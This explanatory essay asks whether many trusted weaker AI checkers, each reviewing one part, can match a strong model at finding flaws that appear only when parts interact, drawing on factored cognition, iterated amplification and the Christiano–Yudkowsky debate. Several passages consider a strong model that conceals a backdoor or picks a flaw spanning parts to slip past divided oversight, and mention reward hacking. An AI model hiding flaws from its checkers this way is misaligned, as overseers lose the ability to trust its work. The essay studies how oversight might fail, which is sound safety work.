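# Whether many weaker AI models, each checking one part, can match a strong model at finding flaws in a whole system

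## What is being asked, and why checking the parts may miss a flaw in the whole

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. In several proposals, people cut a large piece of work into parts, give each part to a separate checker, and combine the checkers' reports. Such a scheme has a fair chance of catching a mistake inside one part, but it is much less clear whether it would catch one that appears only when the parts run together.

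In these schemes, the *strong model* is the more capable one, whose work needs checking or whose ability sets the standard of comparison. A *trusted weaker model* is less capable, but people have reason to believe it is not working against them. They accept its weakness only because they trust it. The strong model might be the best available reviewer of its own code, but people want to establish whether it is honest, and a second copy of it would raise the same doubts. People may trust a weaker model because it has a longer record of use, or because they judge it too limited to keep up a deception.

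The drawback of dividing the work among weaker models is that none of them can take in the whole of a large system. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called some tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the security of a large computer network as an example. One person can't do that job or make sense of enough of the evidence to judge how well someone else is doing it. A weak model checking a large program is in much the same position.

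A checker can be useful without being able to do the task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The strong model's performance improved. But the strong model decides what to do with the criticism, so this arrangement works only if the strong model is trying to get the answer right. A checker has a harder job when its verdict must be reliable without the strong model's help.

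### Splitting the work

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks, having people or models do them separately, and combining the results. *Factored cognition* is the bolder hypothesis that hard thinking in general breaks down into small, mostly independent subtasks, each of which a worker can do with little context. Ought, a research organisation that ran early experiments on the idea, describes the workers in its overview *Factored Cognition* as "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

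The overview starts with a thought experiment about which questions a person could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. In it, the person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each get 15 minutes but run so fast that their answers come back at once. If every copy can also delegate to 100 assistants, the third layer down has a million workers, none of whom spends more than 15 minutes on anything. The question is what such a tree of workers could and could not do. Ought's tutorial says this matters because people can supervise explicit steps of reasoning more easily than a single finished result.

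Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns this picture into a training method. A person splits a question into useful subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model, and composes an answer from their replies. The model then trains on such answers until it can produce them directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can answer slightly harder questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would produce.

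HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the same process. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as that same person would if they had the machine to consult. This creates a tree of people, or of models standing in for them, who answer one another's subquestions. Nobody could build HCH as defined, but it is useful for asking what decomposition could achieve with unlimited resources.

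Both schemes depend heavily on the *joining step*, which combines findings about separate parts into a judgement about the whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives a small example. A person breaks the job of defending some servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how those attacks might interact. The third subtask is different in kind because whoever does it needs findings about both components, in enough detail to see how they would combine. Someone also has to think of including that subtask when dividing up the job.

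Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their experiments could not show how much this matters. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and worked out by hand how to split each one, so the results don't show whether people can split real tasks well.

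### Pounds and newtons

Suppose one module of a spacecraft's control program calculates a thruster's force and outputs the number 10, in pounds-force. A second module reads the 10 as newtons. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the second module underestimates the force by a factor of about 4.45. A reviewer of the first module finds its arithmetic correct, and a reviewer of the second finds its equations of motion correct. Both modules pass review, but the spacecraft drifts off course. This is an *interaction flaw*, a fault that appears only when parts work together.

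Either reviewer could catch the mismatch by knowing one fact about the other module. The reviewer of the reporting module would need to know that the reading module expects newtons, and the reviewer of the reading module would need to know that the number arrives in pounds-force. A *summary* of each module, meaning a short description that others use in place of the module itself, would expose the mismatch if it gave the unit, but would hide it if it read only "returns thruster force". Program analysts have long worked with such summaries, and the difficulty is always knowing beforehand which facts to include.

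Something similar happened to NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost on 23 September 1999. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (NASA, 1999) traced the loss to ground software that gave thruster impulse (force multiplied by time) in pound-seconds, when the navigation software required newton-seconds. After their last course correction, navigators expected the craft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its first closest approach. Later reconstruction put the altitude at 57 kilometres, below the survivable minimum of 80 kilometres.

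The textbook version leaves out that a written interface specification required newton-seconds and the ground software did not follow it. A reviewer who had the specification could therefore have caught the fault by checking that software alone. Whether a fault lies in a part or between parts depends partly on how much people have written down about the boundary and whether the reviewer has read it.

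The orbiter's lopsided solar array added to the damage from the wrong unit. Each thruster firing put only a small error into the estimated course. But the pressure of sunlight on the array kept loading momentum onto the orbiter's flywheels, and to remove it the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. To judge how much the unit error mattered, a reviewer of the ground software would have needed to know something about the shape of the array, which is a much less obvious thing to ask about than a unit.

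The spacecraft's software computed the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. These figures might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not know about them until long after launch. The navigators had taken no part in the design reviews, and the board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for engineers, quotes Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it".

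People who study accidents regard this pattern as ordinary. In *Composing Safe Systems?*, Rushby (2011) writes that when a property that should always hold fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction among the components. He gives this as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft and engines. He also distinguishes unexpected behaviour along a known path from interaction along a path nobody had anticipated. The orbiter's fault travelled along a known path, a file that one team wrote and another read, so a reviewer with a list of connections would at least have known where to look, but such a list would not include a path nobody had anticipated.

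Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also note, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, that accidents can happen when every component works but the components interact unsafely. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, raises the same possibility for the safeguards around AI models. Input filters, output monitors and identity checks might together behave in ways that analyzing each alone would not show.

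### How many combinations there are

One remedy is to check combinations as well as parts. A system of *n* modules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 200 modules, there are 19,900 pairs, 1,313,400 triples and more than 64 million groups of four. At a minute per check, one checker would need about two weeks for the pairs and about two and a half years for the triples.

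Many copies of a model can share the work, so time may be less of a problem than *false positives*, which are reports of flaws that don't exist. A checker that gave a false positive in one check out of a hundred would produce about 200 of them from the pairs and about 13,000 from the triples, and somebody would have to sort through them to find the real flaw, if there was one.

Checking every pair of parts can still miss a flaw. Suppose that three devices may each draw 4 amps from a supply that delivers 10. Any two of them draw 8 amps, which the supply can handle, but all three draw 12, and the supply cuts out. If the summary of each device gives its current, adding the currents reveals the problem without a search through every group of three. The number of combinations shows how much work a blind search would take, but a good step for joining the summaries can sometimes avoid that search.

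Evidence can behave like the three devices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do the research that people then use to judge whether the next model is safe. They imagine ten papers, each offering some evidence that the new model is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers are treated as independent, together they are very reassuring. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they are far less so, and a reader who misses the connection will be overconfident even though no single paper is wrong. They add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. In their view, existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine findings that are uncertain and connected like this, which would make recombining the findings the weak point.

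In practice, the two modules in most of the 19,900 pairs never affect each other, and no sensible reviewer would check every pair. But to skip a pair safely, someone has to know that its modules cannot interfere, which is a judgement about the whole system. Aircraft engineers get that knowledge through what Rushby calls partitioning, which means building shared computers and networks so that one function cannot disturb another except along permitted paths. Programs designed without partitioning lack this assurance.

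### What would count as a match

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether weaker models "match" a strong one, because "match" has at least three meanings.

Under the most lenient standard, the weaker models match the strong one if they find the flaw at all, with no limit on time or the number of checkers. Arguments about HCH are mostly about this standard. It is already higher than the one iterated amplification has to meet as a training method, since Christiano and colleagues need only that several copies of a model together do somewhat better than one copy.

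A buyer of security reviews would want the weaker models not only to find the flaw, but to do so at a similar cost to the strong model and with as few false positives. If they report 13,000 suspected flaws and only one is real, they have in a sense found it, but hardly anyone would say they matched a model that reports only the real one.

The most demanding version of the question assumes that the system's author wants the flaw missed. Accidental flaws can occur within parts or between them, but a hostile author who knows how the checkers will divide the system can choose a flaw that spans several parts. A good record of finding accidental flaws is therefore weak evidence that the checkers will find deliberate ones. This is also the case that makes trusted checkers worth having, since the strong model under review may be the hostile author.

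Accidental errors can resemble deliberately hidden ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even without deliberate sabotage. When developers train a model to win human approval, the remaining errors tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice, even if nobody tried to hide them. They also point out that AI agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. If that holds for checkers, 200 copies of one trusted model are much less useful than 200 independent checkers.

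Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, objected that "Not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output", where "aligned" means, roughly, acting as people intend. In other words, alignment is not a *compositional property*, one that the whole must have if every part has it. Christiano accepted that aligned parts can together do something unaligned, but he thought that good decomposition could avoid this. He called the remaining dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work".

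His side of that dispute implies that enough trusted weaker models can find any flaw a strong model can, if they ask good subquestions and combine the answers well. Yudkowsky's side implies that some understanding exists only when one mind has the whole problem before it, so splitting the problem loses something that adding checkers cannot restore. A third view is that the answer depends on how much information has to pass between a system's parts. On this view, checking by parts should work well where designers have kept that amount small, as in air traffic control, which Dulac and colleagues describe as safe because its sectors interact only through a few controlled handovers.

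## The view that decomposition can match a strong model

Christiano and the researchers at Ought start from the fact, which their critics also accept, that a computer does all its work in tiny steps, each involving only a few numbers. If a long series of such steps can produce an answer, a large enough group of people can produce it too, even if each person carries out only a few steps and nobody follows the whole computation.

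### Any computation in small steps

One of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems shows how this works. A table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The task is to add up the entries for all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can be either digit. A worker asks one helper for the total with the first question mark replaced by 0, asks another for the total with it replaced by 1, and adds the two replies. Each helper does the same with helpers of its own, until no question marks remain and the answer is a single entry in the table. The total for 0??1?? includes sixteen entries, but no worker adds more than two numbers.

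In a talk in May 2018, Ought described a general version in which the workers are people. Each worker receives a question and can answer it, take notes, or put subquestions to other workers, who see only what reaches them through questions and answers. Questions can contain pointers, which stand in for things too long to read, such as a book or a large program. A worker can pass on a pointer to a program without opening it, and a worker answering a later subquestion reads the few relevant lines.

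Suppose one module writes a thruster force in pounds-force and another reads it in newtons. One worker could ask for a list of the values that pass between modules, then have two helpers look up each value's unit, one on the writing side and one on the reading side. Comparing the two replies would expose the mismatch, even though no model in the tree had read a whole module.

Ought claims that workers can carry out any algorithm in this way. Ought (2018) tested this with software that records how a person answers questions and reuses the steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. His recorded steps were enough for the software to evaluate every later expression without him. Ought concluded that if a tree of workers fails at a problem, the workers, with a few minutes each,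 must have failed to come up with the right program, because the tree could have run it.

On its own, this does little for oversight. Clerks with pencils could in principle carry out the arithmetic inside the strong model itself. Their tree would report every flaw that the strong model reports, but it would also leave out any that the model conceals, and no clerk would notice. So the workers have to reach the answer by reasoning that they understand and endorse, and the result about algorithms doesn't show that they can.

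### What it costs, and who finds the split

If every worker consults two others, the number of workers doubles with each layer, so a tree of ten layers has about a thousand workers and a tree of thirty layers has about a billion. Small trees are also slow. In Ought's early trials, groups took at least an hour or two to answer reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes.

Iterated amplification is meant to get the benefit of a deep tree without anyone having to build it, since in each round a model learns to give a small team's answers directly. Ought was therefore happy to consider decompositions that would take an absurd amount of work to run in full. The model has to learn to replace whole branches of the tree, because automating nine steps out of ten would still leave an exponentially large number of steps.

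This saves a great deal of work, but it changes what people have to trust. In notes added to the talk later, Ought acknowledged that the trained network reproduces only the tree's answers, not its individual steps, so people would still need some way to verify that it had learned the right behaviour. Christiano and colleagues likewise expected the trained model to drop the decomposition and perhaps learn to treat the problem as a whole, which they counted as a strength. The version of the scheme that saves work therefore ends in a single new model that is given the whole problem and that people trust because of how they trained it, while the version with steps people can inspect takes much more work.

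Training requires only that a team of copies do slightly better than one copy, and the same researchers gave reasons to expect that. The copies can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel jobs, and they have no office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals even without these advantages. Some gain from teamwork is therefore likely, and small gains could add up over many rounds of training. But a review of one program has no later rounds, so a small gain may not be enough to catch the flaw.

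Finding a good way to split the problem may be harder than finding the resources to do the work. Results on the toy problems are somewhat encouraging, because the model needed only tens of thousands of examples to learn how to split a question, compared with tens of millions to learn the answers directly. But the model was copying handwritten splits, so these figures show only that a model can learn to copy a good decomposition from relatively few examples once somebody has found one.

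Ought's answer is to have the workers in the tree search for the decomposition too. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask other workers to carry out the resulting approach. A larger budget for the first question might change the approach completely. In the server and router example, a group that spent an hour deciding how to search the network might well remember to ask how attacks on the two could combine.

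Ought acknowledged that some problems are especially hard to divide among workers with 15 minutes each, because people solve them with concepts they have built up over weeks. An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is one example. Ought also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in using examples that split fairly concrete problems. To go far beyond what the people involved could do themselves, the workers would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seems much harder to get right. One of the two main questions Ought left open was whether small pieces of work could recover what one person achieves over a long period, for essentially all important tasks.

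### Knowing whatever the strong model knows

Checking is hardest when the strong model wrote the system and knows about a flaw that it has not mentioned. Checkers would then need a property Christiano calls *universality*, which is different from the ability to run any algorithm. Roughly, a group is universal with respect to a model if it is better informed than the model about everything the model could reasonably be said to believe. In his example, a model proposes a computer design with a backdoor, and a universal group knows about the backdoor if it would really work.

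He defined "better informed" in terms of whom we would trust. Write E for our own expectations, E₁ for the group's and E₂ for the model's. The group dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

If a group dominates a model, we adopt the group's estimate even after learning both estimates. For example, if the group puts the chance of a backdoor at 2% and the model behaves as if it were 90%, our own estimate should be 2%. The definition concerns what we have reason to expect, so a model could still get a flaw past a universal group by luck, but not in a way we should have foreseen.

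Universality assumes that the group has a lot of resources. Christiano allowed the group somewhat more computing power than the model it oversees, and in the practical versions the group can also inspect the model's internals or training process. A crowd of trusted weaker models that sees only the finished program has much less information.

The group also has to work out what the model has learned, which is hardest when training has produced a way of reasoning that predicts well for reasons nobody can explain. The group would then have to infer from the method's success what it is detecting. Christiano was tentatively optimistic that a careful enough reasoner could do this, but he called his discussion speculative and doubted that any of the practical schemes he listed would be universal without further mechanisms. The checkers would need universality, and whether any real team could have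 it remains an open question.

### A group that is harder to mislead than its members

Christiano separates two ways a trusted member might go wrong. The first is by chance, which *reliability amplification* addresses by combining members that occasionally fail into a group that fails much less often. If three checkers each go wrong one day in a million, independently, at least two of them will go wrong on the same day only about three times in a trillion days, so a majority vote is far more reliable than a single checker.

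This depends on the failures being independent, which they won't be if something in the input causes them. As Christiano pointed out, a clever argument that would persuade one copy of a model to sabotage the work would also persuade ten copies. He calls the harder problem of making a group more difficult to mislead than any of its members *security amplification*.

He hopes that misleading a careful person takes a fairly complicated message. If the group keeps splitting a complicated question until each worker sees only simple pieces, no worker receives a message complicated enough to mislead them. An attacker would then have to find an input that causes the group itself to produce a misleading piece, which should be harder.

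Christiano made this more exact by defining the complexity of a question as −log μ, where μ is the probability that someone inventing questions at random, in a suitably broad way, would come up with it. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that misleads one member, and k₀ the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further. The scheme requires k₀ < k_A. Christiano thought testers could try 100 million random questions, and he felt fairly safe assuming that none of these would mislead a careful person. He felt unsafe assuming the same for 10³⁰ questions, and he did not know where in between the assumption would start to fail.

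Splitting a question makes it simpler only if the subquestions reveal little about the original. "When did this event happen?" is simple because it could be part of many different inquiries. In Christiano's rough calculation, if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, so that the chance of guessing the original from it is no better than about 1 in 32.

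A worker who can't tell what larger question a piece belongs to is hard to manipulate, but will also struggle to notice that the piece matters to another part of the system, which is a problem when searching for interaction flaws. Ought faced a similar choice over how much workers should write to one another. Short messages are easier to automate and prevent some kinds of attack, but Ought expected the right length to be at least slightly greater than in its examples.

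Christiano was willing to lose some abilities for the sake of security, so by his account a group that splits up its work would not match a strong model at everything. For example, a person who translates by feel may be unable to break that skill into steps. A group that insists on splitting every sentence will therefore translate worse, and after enough rounds it might know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the group could still learn what it needed from outside sources. He later concluded that *meta-execution*, the splitting procedure he had proposed to gain this security, could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

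### Why trust might survive the combining

Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's point about aligned parts, but he thought the danger came from particular optimization pressures rather than from combining parts in itself. These pressures are processes inside a system that push towards a goal other than the one its users intend. He proposed starting with weak agents that contain no such process, combining them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeating.

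Christiano saw two ways the group could still go wrong. In a large enough group, habits or ideas that spread easily might take over, whether or not they serve the group's purpose. The group might also begin a harmful search by accident. Suppose one worker asks "What does the user want?" and another takes the answer and asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions are reasonable, but together they make the group optimize for a description of the user's wishes that may be wrong. This would be an interaction flaw in the group of checkers itself. To avoid it, people would need to understand which combinations of questions are dangerous, and he considered that an important unsolved problem.

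Even if Christiano is right, his argument supports the group's honesty more than its skill. He expected imperfect imitations of people to make plenty of mistakes, and his aim was that being less capable should not make them less trustworthy. That is reassuring in an assistant, but a checker also has to find the flaw, and an honest one can still miss it.

The other advantage proponents claim is that people can inspect the steps. No single model has to be both strong and trusted, because the group gets its strength from the number and arrangement of its members. Any bad result would have to come through a series of steps that people had endorsed, which Ought called "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point than judging results alone. An inspector could catch a worker who misread a unit, but an omission is harder to catch. If nobody asked whether two modules used the same unit,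 every recorded step could be correct even if the two differed.

### What holders say now

Ought later narrowed its claim, describing factored cognition in its notes as a research question and not an approach to alignment on its own. By 2022 it was publishing tools for writing programs that combine many calls to language models, so it was still breaking tasks into parts but had given much of the work to models.

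In 2018 Christiano and colleagues thought it likely that iterated amplification could work on real tasks beyond human scale. Christiano sounds much less confident in a November 2026 interview. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which models earn high scores without doing what people wanted, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. The two statements don't conflict, because controlling superintelligence is a harder test than the one he had in mind in 2018, but the later one doesn't single out decomposition as especially promising.

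Geoffrey Irving is more hopeful. He helped develop debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Like amplification, debate breaks a question into subquestions. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

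## The view that some understanding is lost when a problem is split

Sceptics of decomposition raise two problems, one of ability and one of trust. Workers who each see a small piece may never reach an answer that one capable thinker would reach, or they may reach it in a way that leaves none of them able to judge it. The two problems are easy to confuse, and some replies to the first make the second worse. Yudkowsky's main example in his 2018 exchange with Christiano illustrates this.

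### Algebra in a day

Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic and runs for one day before it ends. The agent is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of such agents could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. (For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.)

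He chose Hessian-free optimization because he could think of no everyday comparison for it. People can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain this method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

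Yudkowsky based the one-day limit on the training method, because nobody could collect enough examples of people's work if each took a month. He was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things, but he doubted that short-lived workers could, especially as he expected the first ones to be less intelligent than an average person.

Zhu (2018) replies in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones, a reply Christiano broadly endorsed. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion. Zhu suggests that if this sounds absurd, it is because people have poor intuitions about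 what 2 billion years of thought could achieve.

But this calculation is about one person who remembers everything they have learned. Two billion years is about 730 billion one-day shifts, and each worker would have to pick up exactly where the last one stopped. The dispute is over whether they could. Zhu concedes that accumulating knowledge looks difficult for a tree whose workers can only ask and answer questions. The proposed remedy is a stronger version of HCH, in which workers can also write to one another directly and share a memory. Knowledge of calculus would build up in that memory while the workers acted "much like ants in an ant colony", though Zhu was still somewhat confused about the details.

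A group that works like an ant colony might answer the objection about ability, but it is very close to what Yudkowsky feared when it came to trust. He called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't know what it is about, so the room's replies don't reflect that person's preferences.

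Similarly, if the calculus exists only in the shared memory, well-meaning workers can't tell whether the group is using it for good or for harm. Letting them refuse a step wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which step to refuse. Unless somebody comes to understand the whole, which doesn't seem possible in a day, the workers are running a program whose purpose none of them can judge. Zhu lists this as one of the agenda's open problems and asks whether people can safely split every task they care about without in effect building an AI "out of human transistors".

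Christiano thought that experiments could settle much of this. Yudkowsky's own example, inventing new algorithms, was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so Christiano wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He also asked Yudkowsky to be more precise about what would fail. Such experiments seem the right way to settle what a group can do. They would be less useful for deciding whether to trust it, because a group could succeed at a task whether or not anyone in it understood why.

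Yudkowsky also pointed out that a group of this kind has no outside measure of success. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could improve by playing because the rules of Go determine who has won. Without such a rule, a program that does slightly better when given more time has only its own evaluations to learn from, and these may stop improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for as long as they like, but he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers, even when thinking in short stretches.

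This is a practical problem for a group of checkers because, if they all conclude that a program is sound, they have no sign that they missed a flaw. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many the group finds, but that measures performance only on the types of flaw the researchers thought to plant.

### Skills that do not come in steps

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has described another intuition against factored cognition, using the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could answer some very hard problems immediately. When asked how, Ramanujan said roughly that he saw the answer should be a continued fraction and then asked himself which one. It is hard to see how to divide that process between workers.

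*Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, argues that Ramanujan wasn't using a special faculty. He couldn't observe the steps behind his results, but nobody can observe how their brain works out where a ball will land either. The essay holds that nearly all thinking is hidden from the thinker, and that people speak of intuition when they can't explain an impressive result afterwards. It uses the word "primitives" for the steps a mind can take without conscious work. A worker can combine primitives but can't split them, and people usually acquire new ones through long experience. A group of short-lived workers could therefore start with an expert's primitives but could not add many.

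Zhu answers that in the game of Go, workers can replace a player's feel for the board with an exhaustive search through possible moves. This is a fair answer if the number of workers is unlimited. Christiano conceded that splitting would make translation worse, and Zhu reports Christiano's view that workers might have to rely on regularities alone, such as that one phrase usually corresponds to another.

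This objection is about the weaker models' ability, and how much it matters depends on the flaw. A trusted weaker model has only the intuitions it gained in training, and the strong model presumably has more. The weaker models can still find a flaw if there is also a slow, explicit way to find it, as there is for a mismatch of units. A flaw that the strong model recognises only by a pattern it can't explain would be much harder for them to find.

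### Experience from the office

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees should already know this. He called his argument an uncharitable rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He also cited a discouraging experiment by Ought in which people worked on programming puzzles in short relays.

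Some of Wentworth's examples involve two people who each have half the knowledge that a job needs. A business owner knows what a contract is for, while a lawyer knows how to write one. Wentworth expected an owner with legal expertise to write a much better contract than the two together. He had seen a similar case at a technology company, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. He didn't think businesses had found a general solution to the problem of combining knowledge split between people, though they have long had strong reasons to look for one.

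A bad contract of this sort is somewhat like an interaction flaw. The owner's wishes may be sensible and every clause legally sound, yet one clause may defeat what the owner wanted, and neither person knows enough to notice. One commenter replied that these cases mostly reflect how little information can pass between two human brains. Models can exchange long documents in seconds, so this may be a smaller obstacle for them, but they would still have to know which details to include.

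Another commenter objected that companies plainly achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly all start-ups sold for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that of course 100 people get more done in a month than one person, but factored cognition also requires the group to succeed without any one member doing a large part of the thinking.

He accepted that some work divides well, giving assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan to align AI mainly by splitting problems has to split every subproblem, then the subproblems of those, and so on. A single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial is enough to spoil the result. For example, if a plan has 500 subproblems and each has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that they all do is less than 1%.

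Reviewing one program is a smaller job than aligning AI, because the checkers only need to be able to split the problems that lead to that program's flaws. Wentworth's point is therefore much weaker for accidental flaws, but it applies strongly again when the program's author is hostile and can choose the flaw.

An engineer who had worked on many hardware teams argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. He said the project would fail if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced them. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away once someone realised what the customer really needed.

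This argument bears more directly on interaction flaws than the others from working life. Someone who knows both the laser and the algorithm can see a solution that involves both, and could see a flaw that involves both for the same reason. The engineer's experience suggests that checkers should have large, overlapping parts of a system, though a weak model may not be able to take in parts that large. It does not show that a single reviewer must know everything, since his teams of ten worked.

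### Would copies of one agent do better?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether experience with human institutions carries over. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming that the people in them want different things. Dai argued that without this assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the theory disappear. For example, copies of one agent with a shared goal would lack the incentive that employees have to claim credit for other people's work. Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth was too confident.

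Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even people who agree on what they want have to find out how their actions affect one another. A participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. That ended most of the negotiating, because each person could use the price to judge how much their outings affected the others.

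Dai answered that the effort of working out such costs needn't matter in HCH, where labour is free and unlimited. That seems a fair reply about the idealised scheme. But people who run real checkers have a budget, so they still face the problem Wentworth raised, that workers can agree completely about the goal and still not know which of their findings another worker needs.

Shah gave a different reason to expect more from AI. A company that wants its staff to work together better has to train every employee, so the effort grows with the number of people. With copies of one model, developers can design an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if better procedures are the reason for hope, proposals should make them central and people should already be testing them.

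Wentworth was less impressed by Shah's point about scale. Shah argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend almost any scheme by saying it might behave differently at an enormous size.

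Wentworth also described how a group can go wrong even if every member means well. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker may pass it up, whether or not it is correct. In an enormous tree, workers at every level would choose among many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be the most persuasive of a vast number. People also tend by reflex to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing and more likely to be passed up.

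This objection is mainly about trust, and it expands on a danger that Christiano had already acknowledged. How serious it is depends partly on whether the group can test the claims it hears. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run experiments. Software reviewers often can, so a test may expose a persuasive false alarm. A persuasive assurance that two modules never affect each other is harder to test, because a few runs without trouble don't prove it.

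The same pressure could also affect honest reports of interaction flaws. The facts that expose a clash of units are dull, and a worker who knows only one of them has no reason to think it urgent. If workers pass on what seems striking, they may drop these facts long before they reach someone who could use them.

### When every part is understood

Wentworth also made the complaint about trust in a more general form. He understands how transistors work, how engineers wire them into a processor, how to write programs for that processor, and how to build and train a neural network from scratch, yet he doesn't understand what goes on inside a trained network. So a person can understand every piece of a system, and how the pieces connect, without understanding the system. Similarly, confirming that no individual logic gate in a computer behaves suspiciously would do almost nothing to stop the computer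 from running a malicious program.

He made an exception for very capable agents. If each can predict how the whole group will behave, and they can coordinate, each can choose actions that make the group behave well. Agents too limited to model the whole can't do this, and that includes a trusted weaker model checking one part of a large system.

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replied that every proponent of factored cognition would agree that understandable pieces can make an incomprehensible whole. But proponents believe people can choose to combine the pieces so that the whole is understandable too. His examples were semiconductor factories with billions of components, the Linux operating system kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of people. He saw the task as more engineering than research, and his main worry was that it might be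 much easier to build equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret.

Another commenter doubted that people understand such systems as well as Vendrov implied. The commenter argued that people understand them at a high level but lack the solid guarantees needed for a dangerous AI. But researchers in formal verification have worked out conditions under which some properties of a system's parts carry over to the whole.

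Vendrov's reply is stronger as advice to builders than to checkers, because builders can choose a design whose parts are easy to reason about together. Checkers usually have to take the design they are given, and a hostile author has no reason to choose a clear one. The people in charge could refuse any work without a clear design, but they might then have to give up some of the power that Vendrov expected opaque systems to provide more easily.

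Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty. Anyone can test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as secretly sending out radio signals. Christiano proposed using an overseer that is smarter than the AI and has some insight into the AI's thinking, and also searching for situations in which the AI would behave badly. He called both of these hard problems.

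If each trusted model is weaker than the strong one, that overseer would have to be the group as a whole, so his answer about trust depends on whether the group can match the strong model's ability.

### Leaving the meeting early

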